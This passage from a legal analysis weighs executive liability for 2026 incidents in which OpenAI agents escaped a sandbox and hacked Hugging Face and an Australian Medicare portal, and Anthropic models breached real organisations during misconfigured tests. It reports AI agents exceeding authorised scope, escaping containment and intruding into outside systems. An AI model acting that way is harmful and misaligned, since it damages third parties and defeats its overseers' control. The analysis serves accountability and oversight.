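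On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a timely response to a specific warning, and it probably cost the company money. The decision protected customers and the people whom customers' agents might have harmed. But it did not address the danger behind the July breach, which came from a model OpenAI never planned to release. Whether shelving the model was enough depends on whether OpenAI kept running it internally, and with what access.

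### The Medicare portal and the duty to report

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics related to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion in June, so executives can hardly have had a duty to report it then. The duty could have begun only in August, when the company discovered the intrusion. OpenAI notified the government between ten days and nearly six weeks later, depending on the exact date of discovery. By comparison, it shared its findings with Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection.

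The delay may have had an innocent explanation. OpenAI was reviewing months of agent activity, and confirming that an agent had entered a system and what it had taken can be slow. An early, inaccurate notice might also have caused needless alarm. But a government cannot secure a portal or warn affected people if it does not know about the intrusion, so a superior with good reason to believe one had occurred should normally have given a provisional warning within days. Whether the delay was reasonable depends largely on when an investigator first concluded that an agent had probably entered the portal, and when someone with authority to notify Australia learned of it. If both happened in early September, the superior delayed little, but if a senior person had known since early August, OpenAI would need a good explanation.

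It is also unclear how serious the intrusion was. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes a health statistics portal, while California's complaint refers to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that the agents accessed non-public data. None of these establishes whether the agents saw individual patients' records, which would affect how urgently the government needed to know.

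KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach. By mid-November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but it had told the state's investigators that there had been more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. The larger figure counts losses of control rather than successful attacks, and some of the incidents may have harmed nobody. Without a rule on which incidents to report, it is hard to say whether the company was hiding something or reasonably leaving out minor incidents.

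### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches involved two Claude models and an internal model, and that one of them published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

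OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, but a misconfigured test may have no working barrier. In these incidents, whoever set up the test made the mistake, so the executives' control depends on who that was. If Anthropic's staff set it up, their managers were ordinary superiors of the people who made the mistake. If an outside firm did, Anthropic's executives had less direct control, though the company could at least stop the work, as it did when it later halted external cyber evaluations. The contracts and the records of who approved the settings would show how the companies had divided the work.

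The misconfiguration also makes it easier to decide what measures were needed. Before a hacking test, somebody should check that the agents cannot reach the real internet. The check takes little effort, and a superior can insist on it without understanding much about the model. Anthropic's executives might therefore have a weaker defence on prevention than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's agents did more damage. But a chief executive who had required such checks, and had no reason to think that staff were skipping them, would have done what the job required. A court would want to see the testing instructions and find out whether staff followed them.

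Knowledge is harder to establish. Anthropic disclosed the incidents more than three months after the earliest tests, and much depends on when its staff first saw signs of the breaches. If they saw none until July, executives did not know about the earlier breaches and could not have consciously disregarded them. Under a negligence standard, the prosecutor could still ask why nobody had checked, after a test, which computers the agents had contacted. Anthropic would argue in its defence that it found the incidents itself and made them public.

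Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. If it happened before 30 July, the first search was incomplete. If it happened afterwards, the case against the executives would be stronger, because they already knew their tests could reach real organisations.

### What investigators had found by December

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator is publicly known to have made findings about any of these incidents. California's lawsuit is the furthest along of the known proceedings, but its claims are unproven. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may add later. No executive is a named defendant, unlike in the Florida Attorney General's earlier lawsuit over ChatGPT.

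California claims public nuisance and unfair competition, so it can win without proving what any individual knew, but the lawsuit may still produce the best evidence about individuals. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of documents before trial could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep those documents private. OpenAI denies stonewalling the state's investigation, says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times, and says it has not found another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. Its spokesman objected that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has. That objection is relevant to what counts as normal practice, though a company can follow normal practice and still be careless.

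Myrow also reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. The demand may help a later case against an executive more than any hearing would, because such a case could depend on a few messages from early July. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI released the model. That is wrong if OpenAI's account is correct, and the difference matters because several proposed laws treat released models and internal tests differently.

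*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate inquiries by Republicans and Democrats in Congress. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and that he called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. His criticism fits the decisions of 27 June and 7 July better than the response after 19 July. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate homeland security committee, plans a hearing on AI risks early in the new Congress, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Australian investigators could help most with the Medicare case, because their government has its own record of what OpenAI told it and when.

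### The outcome under three rules

Article 28(b) as written would cover none of these incidents, because none was an international crime. If a domestic law copied the article but replaced international crimes with computer crimes, prosecutors would still need an employee who had committed one. Whoever restarted OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July may have been reckless, but nothing published suggests that this person meant the agents to attack anyone or was virtually certain that they would. If recklessness were enough for the offence, the next question would be whether a superior had consciously disregarded clear information. The leaders of incident response would be closest to liability, depending on what they knew about the takeover. There is no public evidence that the chief executive had such information before 19 July. The cases over the Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests would be weaker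 still, because no superior is publicly known to have been warned before those intrusions.

The *Park* standard would produce nearly the opposite result. If Congress made it an offence for a company's AI agent to break into outside computers, prosecutors could charge any officer who had the authority to prevent it, whatever that officer knew. That would probably include the chief executives of both companies and whoever ran research or security. OpenAI's executives could argue that they were powerless against a flaw nobody had known about, but they could have cancelled the tests or cut the sandbox's network connections without knowing about it. Anthropic's executives would have an even weaker defence, because someone could have corrected the misconfigured test before it began. On these facts, *Park* might make senior people at most of the leading AI companies guilty of an offence. Supporters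 could reply that this reflects how carelessly the industry has run its tests, and the usual penalties under *Park* are light enough to make that reply reasonable.

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, neither developer could easily deny notice, since both were testing their models' hacking ability at the time. The dispute would be about safeguards. OpenAI had a sandbox, network controls and some monitoring, but it had removed the safeguards it uses in its products and was not running the chain-of-thought monitoring it later adopted. A jury might accept these arrangements for the first tests in the spring, but it would be much less likely to accept them for the tests that began on 7 July, two days after responders found the takeover. Anthropic would have to argue that its safeguards were reasonable even though someone had misconfigured them.

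Either company could face liability under the bill, but executives who merely failed to intervene might not. The bill could not lead to convictions for the 2026 incidents, since Congress cannot make conduct criminal after the event. It also would not punish a delay like the one before OpenAI notified Australia, because it reportedly covers hacking and safeguards, not notification. The *Park* standard could cover such a delay, but only if a statute first set a deadline for notification.
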